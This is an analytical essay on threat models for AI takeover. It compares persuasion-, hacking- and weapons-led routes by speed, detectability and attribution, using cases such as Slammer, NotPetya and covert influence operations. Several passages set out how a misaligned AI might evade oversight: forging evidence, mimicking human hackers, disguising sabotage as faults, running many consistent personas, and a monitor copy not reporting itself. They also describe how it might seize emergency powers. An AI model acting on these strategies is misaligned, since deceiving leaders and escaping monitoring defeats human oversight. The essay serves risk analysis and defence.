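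People targeted by a deception can still doubt what they see. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a handful of missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles. A malfunction had caused that report, but an AI creating a false alarm deliberately would try to make it fit the officer's expectations and could forge supporting evidence from several sources.

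### When persuasion opens a door and when it confers power

A takeover can involve deceiving people and still be cyber-led or weapons-led. In those scenarios the AI uses enabling persuasion, which gets it past one obstacle before something else, such as a cyberattack or a weapon, decides the outcome. A takeover is persuasion-led when the persuasion is decisive, meaning that it is what gives the AI power over people.

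Three features help distinguish the scenarios: how many people the AI must persuade, how long they must stay persuaded, and what the AI keeps once they learn the truth.

| Case | People persuaded | How long it must last | What remains after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and the maintainer, had it worked | One | Until the target's server downloads the code | Any access the code has already given |
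| Binance | A job-seeking engineer | A few weeks, until he opens the file | The access, and later the money |
| The laboratory in Clymer's story | Perhaps hundreds | Until the pathogens are ready | The pathogens |
| A politician's trusted AI adviser | One | Years | Very little, if the politician can still dismiss it |
| The AI adviser in Sotala's Google story | Dozens of executives | Years | Very little, if the executives can still overrule it |

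The number of people involved is the least reliable way to compare these scenarios. A takeover that relies on popular support needs far more people than a phishing attack, but one politician with enough authority could matter more than hundreds of deceived laboratory workers. Whether the people are interchangeable matters more. A hacker can use almost any employee with the right access and try another if the first refuses, while a plot that needs a president's cooperation may have no substitute.

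How long the deception has to last is a more useful distinction. Even if the engineer at Binance had realised the next morning that the job was fake, the attackers would still have had access to his computer unless he acted. An adviser has to remain convincing through bad news, arguments with rivals and changes of staff. That is much harder, and success at phishing is weak evidence that an AI could do it.

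The most informative of these features is what the AI would keep if its deception were exposed. Suppose everyone it had deceived learned the truth the next day. The persuasion was enabling if the AI would still have what it needed, and decisive if its power would disappear because people stopped cooperating. Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, still counts as persuasion-led when people give it computing power in the hope of a cure, because at that point they could presumably switch the computers off again.

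An AI can gain power through persuasion and later keep it by force. A president who trusts an AI can withdraw that trust, but this would have little effect after the president has replaced the army with robots that obey the AI. It makes sense to classify such a takeover by the persuasion step, since that is when people gave up their ability to refuse.

Some cases are hard to classify. In Forethought's scenario, where plotters falsely tell soldiers that a coup has already succeeded, the lie has to reach many people but may need to last only a few hours. The plotters' power would depend on the lie if the soldiers could still reverse the coup after discovering the truth. But if loyal troops had handed over their weapons by then, the lie would have helped the plotters take power by force. The scenario doesn't specify which would happen, and in an actual coup it might be unclear until somebody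 tried to resist.

Better phishing and more convincing fake interviews lower the level of capability an AI needs for a cyber-led or weapons-led takeover, because they help it get past guards and suppliers. They are much weaker evidence that people would let an AI rule them. Similarly, a software maintainer's rejection of a stranger's code is little evidence that a minister who has taken an AI's advice for years would resist that AI.

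## How fast each route could run

A takeover has three phases, and a route that is fast in one can be slow in another. Hacking is therefore not necessarily faster overall than persuasion, even though a phishing email can succeed within a minute and an AI adviser might need years to become indispensable. During preparation, the AI gathers access, money, knowledge or trust, mostly out of sight. Execution starts with the decisive act, such as shutting down a grid, releasing a pathogen or getting a president to sign an order. Consolidation means turning that success into lasting control. People will usually lose their last chance to prevent the outcome during execution. They could lose it earlier if the preparation has already disabled their defences, or later if the decisive act succeeds but the AI can't yet govern.

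Chin compares a sudden AI takeover with the Chilean coup of 11 September 1973, when the armed forces overthrew Salvador Allende's government. The decisive fighting took less than a day, but the officers had plotted beforehand and their regime spent years securing its position. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a similar pattern. A misaligned system behaves well until it has enough political or economic influence, controls critical infrastructure, or has made people too dependent to resist, and then it suddenly changes its behaviour. Such a takeover looks fast if it is timed only from that change, which leaves out the earlier build-up.

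*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) counts minutes to a couple of weeks as fast, and months to years as slow. It treats a fast catastrophe as a chain of six conditions that must all hold. For example, a superintelligent AI may still lack knowledge its plan requires. If getting that knowledge takes a year, the plan takes at least a year, however quickly the AI thinks.

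### Hacking: minutes to spread, months to prepare

The Morris worm, a self-copying program, began to spread across the internet on the evening of 2 November 1988, when the network connected about 60,000 computers. According to the US Congress's audit office (GAO, 1989), the first reports came in at 9 p.m. and the worm had infected thousands of machines by early morning. A Harvard researcher who questioned users thought it infected between 1,000 and 3,000 computers in total. The often-repeated figure of 10 per cent of the internet within 24 hours, or about 6,000 computers, is shaky because it applies an estimate for MIT's own machines to the whole internet.

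The Slammer worm of January 2003 was far faster. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, found that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Growth with a constant doubling time follows a simple formula:

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here N₀ is the starting number, t is the elapsed time and d is the doubling time. At its initial rate, Slammer would have spread from one computer to 75,000 in about two minutes and 18 seconds. It did infect at least that many, but it took around ten minutes to reach 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines, because its own traffic clogged the networks and more and more of the computers it tried were already infected.

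In 2017, Russian military hackers aimed a destructive program called NotPetya at Ukraine, and it also spread to the Danish shipping company Maersk. Maersk's technology chief says in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief* that the program infected 55,000 user devices and 7,000 servers within seven minutes, by which point there was nothing left for it to infect.

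None of these programs could make a particular machine do a particular job. To do that, an attacker has to learn how the machine works, which takes much longer. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Maschmeyer timed five Russian cyber operations against Ukraine and found that they took between 3 and 31 months from the start of development to the end of the attack. The hackers who caused the December 2015 blackout sent their phishing emails in May 2014. They needed about five months to reach the systems that control the physical equipment and another fourteen to learn how to use them. They then cut power to 230,000 people, and staff restored it within six hours by switching to manual control. The hackers took 31 months to develop their next attack on the grid, which engineers undid in 75 minutes.

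Maschmeyer writes that Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, took about five years to develop. Symantec, the security company that analysed it, traced its development to November 2005 and found that an early version was in circulation by November 2007.

Maschmeyer explains these long preparations by a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. Hackers who hurry have less time to study the target, so they make more mistakes. Doing more damage requires wider access, which gives defenders more chances to notice them. NotPetya took only six months and did the most damage of the five operations, but it spread far beyond its intended targets.

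An insider can shorten the preparation. *Cyber Conflict and Subversion in the Russia-Ukraine War* (Maschmeyer, 2024) describes an attack that disconnected more than 80 per cent of the customers of UKRTelecom, a Ukrainian internet provider, for nearly a day. It took only a month to prepare because the attackers had the login details of an employee in occupied territory. An AI could therefore save months, as well as effort, by deceiving an employee.

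AI could also do the technical work much faster. If an attack on a well-defended target took 10,000 hours of skilled human work, a hundred copies of an AI, each working five times as fast as a person, could do it in 20 hours. If the copies were still under supervision and could secretly spend only 1 per cent of their effort on the attack, they would need 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical time of 15.4 hours on AISI's simulated network is another reason to doubt that the Ukrainian timings will hold for AI. Some delays would remain, because an employee still has to open the file, and an attacker may have to watch a power station through several changes of load before it understands the controls.

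Going from disruption to control would probably be the slowest part. Four of the five operations Maschmeyer studied had no measurable strategic value, and defenders restored power the same day in both blackouts. Even after NotPetya, Maersk delivered 95 per cent of its containers on time, partly because port authorities let it file customs paperwork later. ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack* reports that staff installed 4,000 new servers and 45,000 new PCs in ten days. That is about 2,000 times as long as the infection took, but it is still a short time for taking over a company, and even shorter for a country. An AI that relied on disruption would have to force a surrender before the repairs were finished, or keep defeating the people making them.

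### Weapons: from half an hour to a decade

A long-range nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a nearby submarine could arrive in less than half that time. Nobody can recall a missile after launch. Since the missiles already exist, an AI's preparation would be to get control of them or get somebody to launch them, which could take years or never succeed. Consolidation would also be very slow, because the attack would have destroyed many of the power stations and factories the AI needed and killed many of the workers.

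An epidemic takes longer, though its early stages follow the same doubling formula. If 100 people are infected and the number doubles every five days, it reaches a billion after about 116 days, assuming nothing slows the spread. But people stay at home, some become immune and governments impose restrictions. If this lengthened the doubling time to 15 days, reaching a billion would take almost a year.

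The same arithmetic explains why an epidemic can look manageable until quite late. There would have been only about a million cases fifty days before the billionth.

A new pathogen also takes a long time to prepare. In Clymer's story, U3 thinks hundreds of times faster than human experts, but its biggest delay is waiting for laboratory experiments, many of which take days. It runs as many tests as it can in simulation and still needs about four months to make its main weapon.

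Building a robot force would be slower still. A force of 10,000 robots that doubled every year would take almost 17 years to reach a billion. Doubling every three months would cut that to a little over four years, but mines and chip plants would have to expand just as quickly. In the story, U3 attacks in 2026, and robots outnumber human workers by 2031, after the pathogens have killed 97 per cent of humanity. An AI could avoid much of this wait if companies and governments had already built the robots for their own purposes.

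### Persuasion: the AI is rarely the slow part

An AI could talk individually with a large part of an electorate in a day. Suppose it can run 100,000 conversations at a time, and ten million people each talk to it for 14 minutes, the median length in the policy experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. It would need 100 rounds of conversations, which would take about 23 hours. With a million conversations at a time, it would take about 2 hours and 20 minutes.

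Getting ten million people to take part is much harder. At the 1.7 per cent reply rate of the midterm campaign that Tadepalli described, getting ten million replies would require texting nearly 590 million people, far more than live in the United States. A popular assistant already has an audience, but its users choose when to talk to it and usually want help with something other than politics.

The effect also has to last. If the fading that Hackenburg and colleagues measured was steady, the effect halved every two to four months, so a single conversation a year before an election would lose most of its benefit by polling day. The AI could return to the subject repeatedly, but ten conversations with each person, a month apart, would take nine months, even though they would use less than ten days of machine time.

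Trust can take even longer to build. An adviser earns it partly by correctly predicting things like whether a product will sell or a bill will pass, and thinking faster doesn't make those results arrive sooner.

Elections have fixed calendars too. The United States elects a president every four years, and the winner takes office more than ten weeks later. Britain can change its government the day after an election, but the next election may be five years away. Appointments are quicker. A prime minister can replace an adviser in an afternoon, though some senior posts need a legislature's approval.

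Once these obstacles are overcome, the decisive act might take only as long as a vote or a signature. Consolidation could also be quicker than on the other routes, because the civil service, the police and the power stations would still be working and would already be under the control of whoever had just given the AI power.

### Persuading one person in a crisis

Influencing one leader can be much faster than influencing a whole population. In 2013, Russian-backed groups tried to turn Ukrainians against a planned agreement with the European Union, partly by putting on rock concerts. Maschmeyer reports that the campaign had no measurable effect. Then President Yanukovych met Vladimir Putin in secret and abandoned the negotiations. Russia was also applying diplomatic pressure, so this isn't a clean example of persuasion. One leader's decision also may not settle the matter. After Yanukovych's,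 tens of thousands of Ukrainians protested, and the government collapsed about three months later.

A crisis could speed up persuasion further, because the leader is already paying attention, there is little time to consult anyone, and the persuasion has to last only until the order goes out. An AI's ability to produce arguments quickly would still be of limited use. At about 240 words a minute, someone with ten minutes to decide could read only eight of the 294-word messages that the AI sent in Hackenburg's experiments. It would matter more whether the leader already trusted the AI and had another source to check. An AI adviser would therefore usually need months or years of preparation to persuade a leader in a crisis.

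An AI could skip that preparation by impersonating someone with authority. In Clymer's story, U3 imitates a military commander and gets a ship to fire. The American president doesn't know whether the strike was a disaster or a stroke of luck, but is unwilling to admit a mistake to voters and asks Congress to authorise war. The lie had to survive for only a few minutes to commit the country to a course that its leaders then defend for their own reasons.

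People don't always act on an alarm. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of incoming missiles to be false. Starting a war also would not, by itself, put an AI in charge.

An AI could gain power more directly if a leader gave it emergency authority. For example, a worm, perhaps released by the AI itself, might be spreading through hospitals and power companies faster than human defenders could contain it, and the AI might offer to take control of the country's networks for 48 hours. If the leader agreed and the AI used that authority to make itself impossible to remove, this would be a persuasion-led takeover.

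Fast cyberattacks could make a persuasion-led takeover faster by giving leaders a good reason to hand over power quickly. An AI's offer to run a country's networks would be hard to refuse because the argument for it is partly correct. After Slammer, Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms had to be automatic, since no administrator could react in time. Maersk reached a similar conclusion after NotPetya, and its systems now disconnect a suspicious computer before contacting its owner. When a program related to NotPetya infected an employee's computer in Russia, it spread to no other device in the company. Letting an AI run a country's networks is a much bigger step than letting software disconnect a laptop, but limits would be easier to set before a crisis than during one.

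### Warning time and response time

Defenders can stop a takeover only if their response time is shorter than the warning time. Warning time is the time between the first visible sign of an attack and irrecoverable loss. Response time is how long defenders take to notice the sign, agree on what it means, decide what to do and do it.

Most of the cases below were not irrecoverable, so the second column gives the time until most of the damage was done.

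| Case | Time from first sign to damage | Time defenders needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer, 2003 | About 10 minutes | Up to an hour before many sites blocked its traffic | Blocking eased the congestion but did not limit the spread |
| Morris worm, 1988 | Hours | About a day to publish repairs, and two days to clean most sites | Thousands of infections but no lasting damage |
| Ukrainian blackout, 2015 | Months | Unknown, since nobody acted on the early signs | A six-hour power cut |
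| Long-range missile | About 30 minutes | Minutes for an attempt to shoot it down | Probably too late for most of the targets in a large attack |
| Epidemic noticed at 10,000 cases, doubling every 5 days | 83 days to a billion cases | Days or weeks for restrictions, and about 11 months for the first Covid vaccines | Restrictions would have to gain time for a vaccine |
| AI adviser that gains influence over years | Possibly years | Perhaps a day to dismiss it | Depends on whether anybody recognises the danger |

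Defenders can sometimes lengthen the warning time as well as respond faster. In an epidemic, restrictions lengthen it by slowing the epidemic's growth. In 1988, many sites disconnected from the internet to keep the Morris worm out, but GAO found that this also made it harder for them to receive the repairs.

A response can fail even when a fix already exists. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw about six months before the Slammer worm exploited it, so the worm infected only computers whose owners hadn't installed the patch.

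### Does slow mean safe?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a common argument that slow AI progress is less worrying. If it takes years to get from human-level to far superhuman AI, people will have time to observe it, develop safety measures and change the rules. The same reasoning seems to make a slow takeover route less worrying than a fast one, because a route that takes years gives journalists, rivals and disappointed allies many chances to interfere.

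But this time is useful only if someone can see what is happening. The same work considers a case in which AI improves rapidly inside laboratories but reaches the wider economy slowly. Outsiders might then know little about its abilities until a company released it. Similarly, a long preparation can leave defenders with almost no warning if all of it is hidden.

Even visible signs may not lead to action. All the Ukrainian power companies in the 2015 attack discovered the intrusion months before the blackout, and Maschmeyer found that none of them reported it or acted on it. Chile's government also had a warning when a tank regiment revolted in June 1973, more than ten weeks before the coup. Loyal troops put the revolt down. In August, Allende appointed Augusto Pinochet to command the army, believing him to be loyal, but Pinochet then helped lead the coup.

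People might also understand the danger and carry on. In stories about slow AI takeovers, competition is usually the reason people keep using the systems after the first accidents. A company that withdraws its AI loses customers, and a country that does so fears falling behind its rivals. So even if a slow takeover leaves people plenty of time to respond, unlike a fast one, they may have strong reasons not to.

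If the monthly chance of being caught stays the same, a slow hacking operation is more likely to fail than a fast one. Suppose that each month there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody notices the operation, understands it and stops it. An operation lasting two months would have about a 10 per cent chance of being stopped (1 − 0.95²), and one lasting two years about a 71 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁴).

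Now suppose that a persuasive adviser faces a 0.5 per cent chance each month, because its work looks like ordinary good advice. Over two years, its total risk would be about 11 per cent (1 − 0.995²⁴), nearly the same as for the two-month hacking operation. The monthly risk might rise as the adviser became more powerful and attracted more scrutiny, or fall if it used its influence to remove the people most likely to object.

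## How visible each route is, and who can be identified as responsible

Those monthly figures treat getting caught as a single event. In practice, defenders can notice that something is wrong and still have no idea what it is, so it helps to separate four questions:

1. Is something happening?
2. Is it hostile?
3. Is an AI behind it?
4. Is the AI acting for itself or for a human?

The first two questions concern detection and the other two concern attribution. Answering one doesn't automatically answer the next. Hospital staff whose computers have stopped working know at once that something is happening, but they might need days to find out whether an attacker or a faulty update caused it.

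| Route | What defenders can usually see | What tends to stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-led | The failure, once something stops working | The earlier intrusion, and whether the failure was an attack |
| Weapons-led | The deaths or the damage | Who made the weapon or ordered its use |
| Persuasion-led | The messages, if they are public | Who organised them, and whether they worked |

### Intruders that nobody has noticed

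Of the three routes, hacking is the hardest to see before it does damage. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigates break-ins and measures how long the intruders were inside before anyone noticed. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) put the median for 2025 at 14 days, up from 11 the year before, and the median for espionage at 122 days.

Some intruders went undetected for nearly 400 days by using a program called BRICKSTORM. They installed it on equipment such as routers, which usually can't run security software. Many organisations delete their activity records after 90 days, so those that found the program later could no longer tell how it had got in.

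An AI preparing a takeover would want to keep its access for as long as possible, like a spy and unlike a criminal demanding a ransom. The espionage figure is therefore the better guide, but even that may be too low. Mandiant can only time intrusions that somebody eventually discovers, which leaves out the best-hidden ones.

Even 14 days is long enough for a fast attacker such as GPT-6.2 Astra to repeat its typical attack on AISI's Zero Energy network about 22 times. Nobody was looking for intruders on that network, and defenders who do look have an advantage. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists defenders' ability to observe their own networks among nine arguments that cyber conflict favours defence. Many defenders don't make full use of this ability. According to Kutscher, organisations found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in only 52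 per cent of cases.

### Faults that look like attacks

Once a system stops working, everyone can see the failure, and the difficulty becomes identifying who is responsible. In November 2026, a series of failures hit large organisations within a week. Microsoft's email and workplace tools went down around the world on the 11th. Two days later, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase had trouble processing payments on the 16th, and on the 17th Apple, the hotel company Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) all had outages.

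*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and the companies found no evidence of an attack or of any link between the outages. Microsoft blamed a defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, and JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug. Even so, conspiracy theories spread on social media, and the outages look a lot like the beginning of a cyber-led takeover.

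The same article describes one real attack, a break-in to an unclassified CIA system, which was much harder to see than the faults. The public learned of it only through the press, and it wasn't clear who was responsible or what information they had accessed.

The NSA's outage also shows that the third question doesn't always have a yes-or-no answer. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many of the world's websites use. The director of national intelligence said that some NSA systems failed to restart after staff patched those flaws. So AI contributed to the outage, but only by helping people make their systems safer.

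Defenders who mistake an attack for a fault will repair the damage and leave the attacker in the system. If they make the opposite mistake, they might retaliate against a country that did nothing, or give emergency powers to an AI that offers to help. Where faults are frequent, people get used to them and are more likely to overlook an attack. An AI could exploit this by making its sabotage look like a bad update.

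### How investigators work out who did it

Rid and Buchanan (2014) argue in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* that attribution in hacking is a matter of degree, although people often describe it as a technical problem that investigators either solve or don't. They say investigators work on three levels. On the technical level, investigators ask how the intruders got in; on the operational level, what kind of attack it was and what sort of attacker could have carried it out; and on the strategic level, who was responsible and why.

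Uncertainty usually grows from one level to the next. Log files and code can show how an intruder got in, but investigators have to infer the motive. Rid and Buchanan point out that a cyberattack causing a small power cut could be a warning, a failed attempt at something much bigger, or an accident by someone who was only exploring the network.

They also argue that attribution depends on what is at stake. Investigators are scarce, so governments and companies focus on the most damaging incidents and may not investigate a harmless-looking intrusion at all. This makes a takeover harder to detect early, because an AI gathering access and money would have good reason to avoid visible damage.

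Rid and Buchanan are fairly optimistic about attribution, at least by states with strong intelligence agencies. Egloff, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, agrees that states have improved at it and that much of the significant activity has been attributed. Attackers make mistakes, and publicity can cause more. The operators of a spying program called Duqu, for example, tried to delete their files after researchers exposed it, but left them recoverable.

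Much of this success came against human attackers, who work regular hours, reuse tools and leave traces of their native language. An AI has fewer such habits, and it could imitate somebody else's by working Moscow office hours and writing its notes in Russian. Unusual speed might suggest that an AI was involved, but it wouldn't rule out human hackers, who now use AI agents too, as in the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025.

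### The anthrax letters and the limits of tracing a pathogen

The damage from a weapons attack is usually obvious, but it may not be clear who was responsible. In autumn 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. The letters killed five people and sickened 17, according to the Justice Department.

Even in the 2001 anthrax attacks, it took a few days to establish that the infections were deliberate. When the first victim fell ill, the US health secretary said that the man had recently drunk from a stream, which suggested a natural cause. The discovery of the anthrax letters showed that it was an attack, but their wording misleadingly pointed to Islamist terrorists.

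Investigators took years to identify who sent the anthrax letters. According to the official account, quoted in Harvard National Security Journal's *FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation* (2010), scientific methods were at first too limited to identify anyone. Investigators had to develop new ones, and by 2007 they had traced the spores to a single flask. Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist, had created and maintained its contents. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, and the FBI closed the case in February 2010 after concluding that he had acted alone.

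Linking the spores to a flask did not identify the person responsible, however, because other scientists had access to the material. Investigators had to rule them out by ordinary detective work, and had earlier suspected a different scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom they later cleared. No court tested the case against Ivins, and in 2011 a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

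Laboratories can now read a pathogen's genome within hours, so the technical part of the investigation would go much faster today. But a genome is most useful when investigators have something to compare it with, as the anthrax investigators did with samples from laboratories that held the same strain. If an AI had designed a new pathogen in a secret laboratory, there might be no matching sample.

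A disease can also pass for a natural outbreak. In 1984, members of a religious group in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella and made 751 people ill. Health officials blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. The attack was uncovered about a year later, after the group's leader publicly accused some of his followers. Years after Covid appeared, scientists and intelligence agencies still disagreed about whether it had come from an animal or a laboratory accident.

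If investigators in Clymer's story traced U3's pathogen to its source, they would find a startup with a deceived staff and a shell company behind it. That would be good evidence of a deliberate attack, but the attacker could just as easily be a hostile state as an AI. Missiles are easier to trace because radar and satellites can show where they came from. Yet when U3 tricks an American ship into firing, everyone can identify the ship, which makes it harder to see that an AI gave the order.

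### Public messages with a hidden organiser

An influence operation has to show its messages to people, so the content is rarely secret. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described one Russian and one Iranian operation whose operators used ChatGPT. The Russian operators controlled the Social Research Center, a supposed Latin American think tank, through an invented leader called Mia Clark. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* that the Russian operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, but also got involved in local politics.

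During protests in Bolivia in May, for instance, they released a fake recording of a water company employee saying that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off the water to La Paz. Officials could easily tell that the claim was false, and the government denied it, but the public didn't learn who had released the recording until October.

The operators used ChatGPT to write internal reports about wages, hiring and firing. OpenAI concluded from these reports that they were running the think tank, not merely working for it. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, adds that these updates to their bosses revealed information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. But OpenAI did not name a specific organisation as responsible for either operation.

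A misaligned AI working for itself would have no boss to update or wages to discuss, so it would have no reason to make the mistake that exposed the Russians. Its copies might still need to coordinate, which could leave other kinds of records.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used them to offer online publications articles about the war between the United States and Iran. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that about a dozen outlets published nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026, so the operation ran in public view for over a year.

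The effect of these operations is even harder to see than who organised them. OpenAI rates operations from 1 to 6 for impact, and most score 1 or 2. The Russian operation scored 5 and the Iranian one 4, but these high scores are based on signs such as official denials and publication by real outlets, rather than evidence that people changed their minds. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats whether such campaigns influence public opinion as an open question.

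Opinion polls would rarely show whether a persuasion operation had worked. If one moved national opinion by one percentage point, an ordinary poll of 1,000 people would probably miss the shift, because the poll's margin of error is about three points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the shift, pollsters would need to question roughly 39,000 people before the operation and another 39,000 after it. Even then, they wouldn't know whether the operation or something in the news had caused the shift.

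### Why honest advocacy and manipulation can look alike

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics by people who conceal who they are or what they want. By this definition, the difference between manipulation and advocacy depends on facts about the speaker that a reader usually can't learn from the text. For example, a worried farmer and a foreign agent posing as one could write the same article against a trade agreement.

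The people who write the text may even be sincere. Antoniuk reports that local employees wrote much of what the Social Research Center published, apparently without knowing that they were working for Russians. An investigator who interviewed them would have found honest researchers.

Operators also join arguments that real people are already having. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, probably run from China, that joined the American debate about AI. Trying to stop them by removing every post with the same opinion would mostly silence Americans.

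Groups of AI personas make the problem worse. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers, clerks and investors. Human operators find it tedious to keep many such characters consistent, so they often copy the same message into many accounts, which is easy to spot. An AI could give each persona its own job, spelling mistakes and opinions about football, and have them disagree on minor points while supporting one another on the main one.

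The remaining clue is coordination, since the personas would still become active at similar times and push towards the same goal. But a legitimate campaign also coordinates its members by telling them what to say and when to write to their representatives, and many of them now ask a chatbot to improve their letters. Real members could therefore look more alike than invented personas.

An AI acting as a personal adviser may never make a false statement that someone could find. Its recommendation that a ministry buy more AI systems could be correct and still be a step towards taking control of the ministry.

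### Why a good detector is usually wrong

Rarity causes a further problem, even for a detector that works well. Suppose that 1 account in 10,000 is hostile, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of hostile accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones. Among a million accounts, 100 are hostile and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones. When it flags an account, the chance that the account is hostile is therefore:

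90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9 per cent

More than 99 in 100 of the detector's accusations would be false. For half of them to be correct, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than 1 in 11,000 honest accounts.

A second, equally good detector would help a lot if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. Of the accounts the first detector flagged, it would also flag 81 hostile and about 100 honest ones, so about 45 per cent of the accounts flagged by both would be hostile. But the mistakes would probably overlap. Both detectors might flag an honest user who writes in a second language and posts at night.

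Investigators can get more reliable results by starting with a lead. If they examine only accounts that share a server with a known operation, perhaps 1 in 10 will be hostile. About 91 per cent of the accounts flagged by the same detector would then be hostile. The Russian operators' internal reports were so valuable partly because they provided leads of this kind.

The same arithmetic applies to hacking, where security staff deal with many false alarms. But they can examine a suspicious computer and may find a malicious program that confirms the alarm was real, while someone checking a suspicious opinion has no comparable evidence to find.

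### Is persuasion the stealthiest route?

Persuasion may be easier to notice than hacking, which can go undetected by everyone. An AI that wants to win over a population has to talk to a great many people, and some of them will become suspicious and tell someone. If it talked to ten million people and only one in 100,000 reported it, there would still be 100 reports.

The other argument is that AI companies hold records of what their models say. The Russian operators left such records when they used a model to plan their work. If a misaligned chatbot were gradually pushing its users towards some political goal, its developer could compare millions of conversations and might see a pattern that no single user could.

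Both arguments are weaker than they look. The 100 correct reports would arrive among many more from people who were mistaken, so somebody would still have to pick them out. Records help only if someone who isn't under the AI's influence reads them. A company's staff couldn't read hundreds of millions of users' conversations, so the company would have to give most of the work to AI. If that AI were a copy of the misaligned model, it might not report itself.

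Each company also sees only the activity on its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an actor that moved between companies' models. OpenAI made the connection only because Anthropic had published its own findings. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers leaves no records with its developer, and a government may keep conversations on a classified network to itself.

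The number of people the AI has to reach also matters. The first argument hardly applies to an AI that advises one president, because it doesn't have to reach millions. The only person who could report it may be the president, who trusts it.

Another advantage of persuasion is that people might not discover the takeover even after the AI has won, because an AI that rules through their trust never has to threaten them. An AI that takes power through threats must eventually make its demands known. It could speak through a human ally or pretend to be a foreign government, but its victims would know that somebody was coercing them.

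If stealth means that nobody sees anything, the claim is wrong about mass campaigns, because a political movement is much easier to notice than a quiet intrusion. The claim is more convincing if stealth means that people see what is happening but don't recognise it as hostile. The stealthiest form of persuasion is probably a trusted AI adviser to a few powerful people, since its conversations are private and its advice looks like ordinary help.

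### Is the AI acting for itself?

The fourth question is difficult to answer on every route. States already create a similar problem by leaving attacks to hackers outside the government, as *Honing Cyber Attribution* discusses. Investigators may identify the hackers and still not know whether a government gave the order. Similarly, a person who used an AI to attack someone could claim that it had malfunctioned, and a misaligned AI could hire criminals and let them take the blame.

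The cases may also become harder to tell apart as AI improves. According to the paper that defined HACCAs, relying on human operators, for instance to set up servers, makes an attack easier to trace. Attackers therefore have a reason to let their agents do everything themselves, and an agent working without human help would look very much like one that had escaped.

Catching the AI might not settle the question either. AISI could rerun the July 2026 test as often as it liked, but its explanation of the model's behaviour still differed somewhat from Anthropic's. Investigators of a real attack might have only a few damaged log files and no access to the model.

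Engineers can repair a network and doctors can treat patients without knowing who is responsible, but other responses depend on who that is. If a person gave the order, police can arrest that person or a government can threaten retaliation. If the AI was acting for itself, neither would stop it, and every other copy of the same model would come under suspicion, including any the investigators were using. A government that wrongly blamed a rival state could also start a war while the AI responsible was still running.

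## Why gradual, lawful-looking seizures of power meet less resistance than coups

People who notice a grab for power and know who is behind it still have to decide whether to resist. Tanks outside parliament can bring crowds onto the streets within hours, but a new procedure for appointing judges rarely does, even though it may matter just as much in the end. An AI that relied on persuasion would therefore have good reason to prefer lawful-looking changes of this kind.

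### From tanks to legislation

A coup is a sudden, illegal seizure of state power. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) defines it more narrowly, as an illegal attempt by the military or other state elites to oust a sitting executive. Bermeo calls it an executive coup when elected leaders suspend the constitution to gain power in one move.

Backsliding is the gradual dismantling of checks on power by officeholders, often by legal means. Bermeo also uses the word for coups, and calls the gradual kind "executive aggrandizement". Its defining feature is that each change is either put to some sort of vote or made by a freely elected official, so the leader can present it as what the people wanted.

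According to Bermeo, coups against democracies were common in the 1960s, but successful ones had almost disappeared by the early 2000s. There were five executive coups in the 1990s and only one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger. One reason is that foreign governments began to cut off aid after illegal seizures of power. Ambitious leaders responded by using elections, referendums and parliamentary majorities to gain power instead.

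Bermeo's figures stop at 2014, and coups have since become somewhat more common again. Soldiers overthrew elected presidents in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger between 2020 and 2023.

In *Stealth Authoritarianism*, Varol (2015) describes how governments make it harder for power to pass from one party to another by using legal mechanisms that also exist in respectable democracies. For example, a government sues journalists for libel instead of jailing them, and prosecutes opponents for tax evasion instead of for opposing it. It also passes election laws that are supposed to prevent fraud but mainly hurt its rivals.

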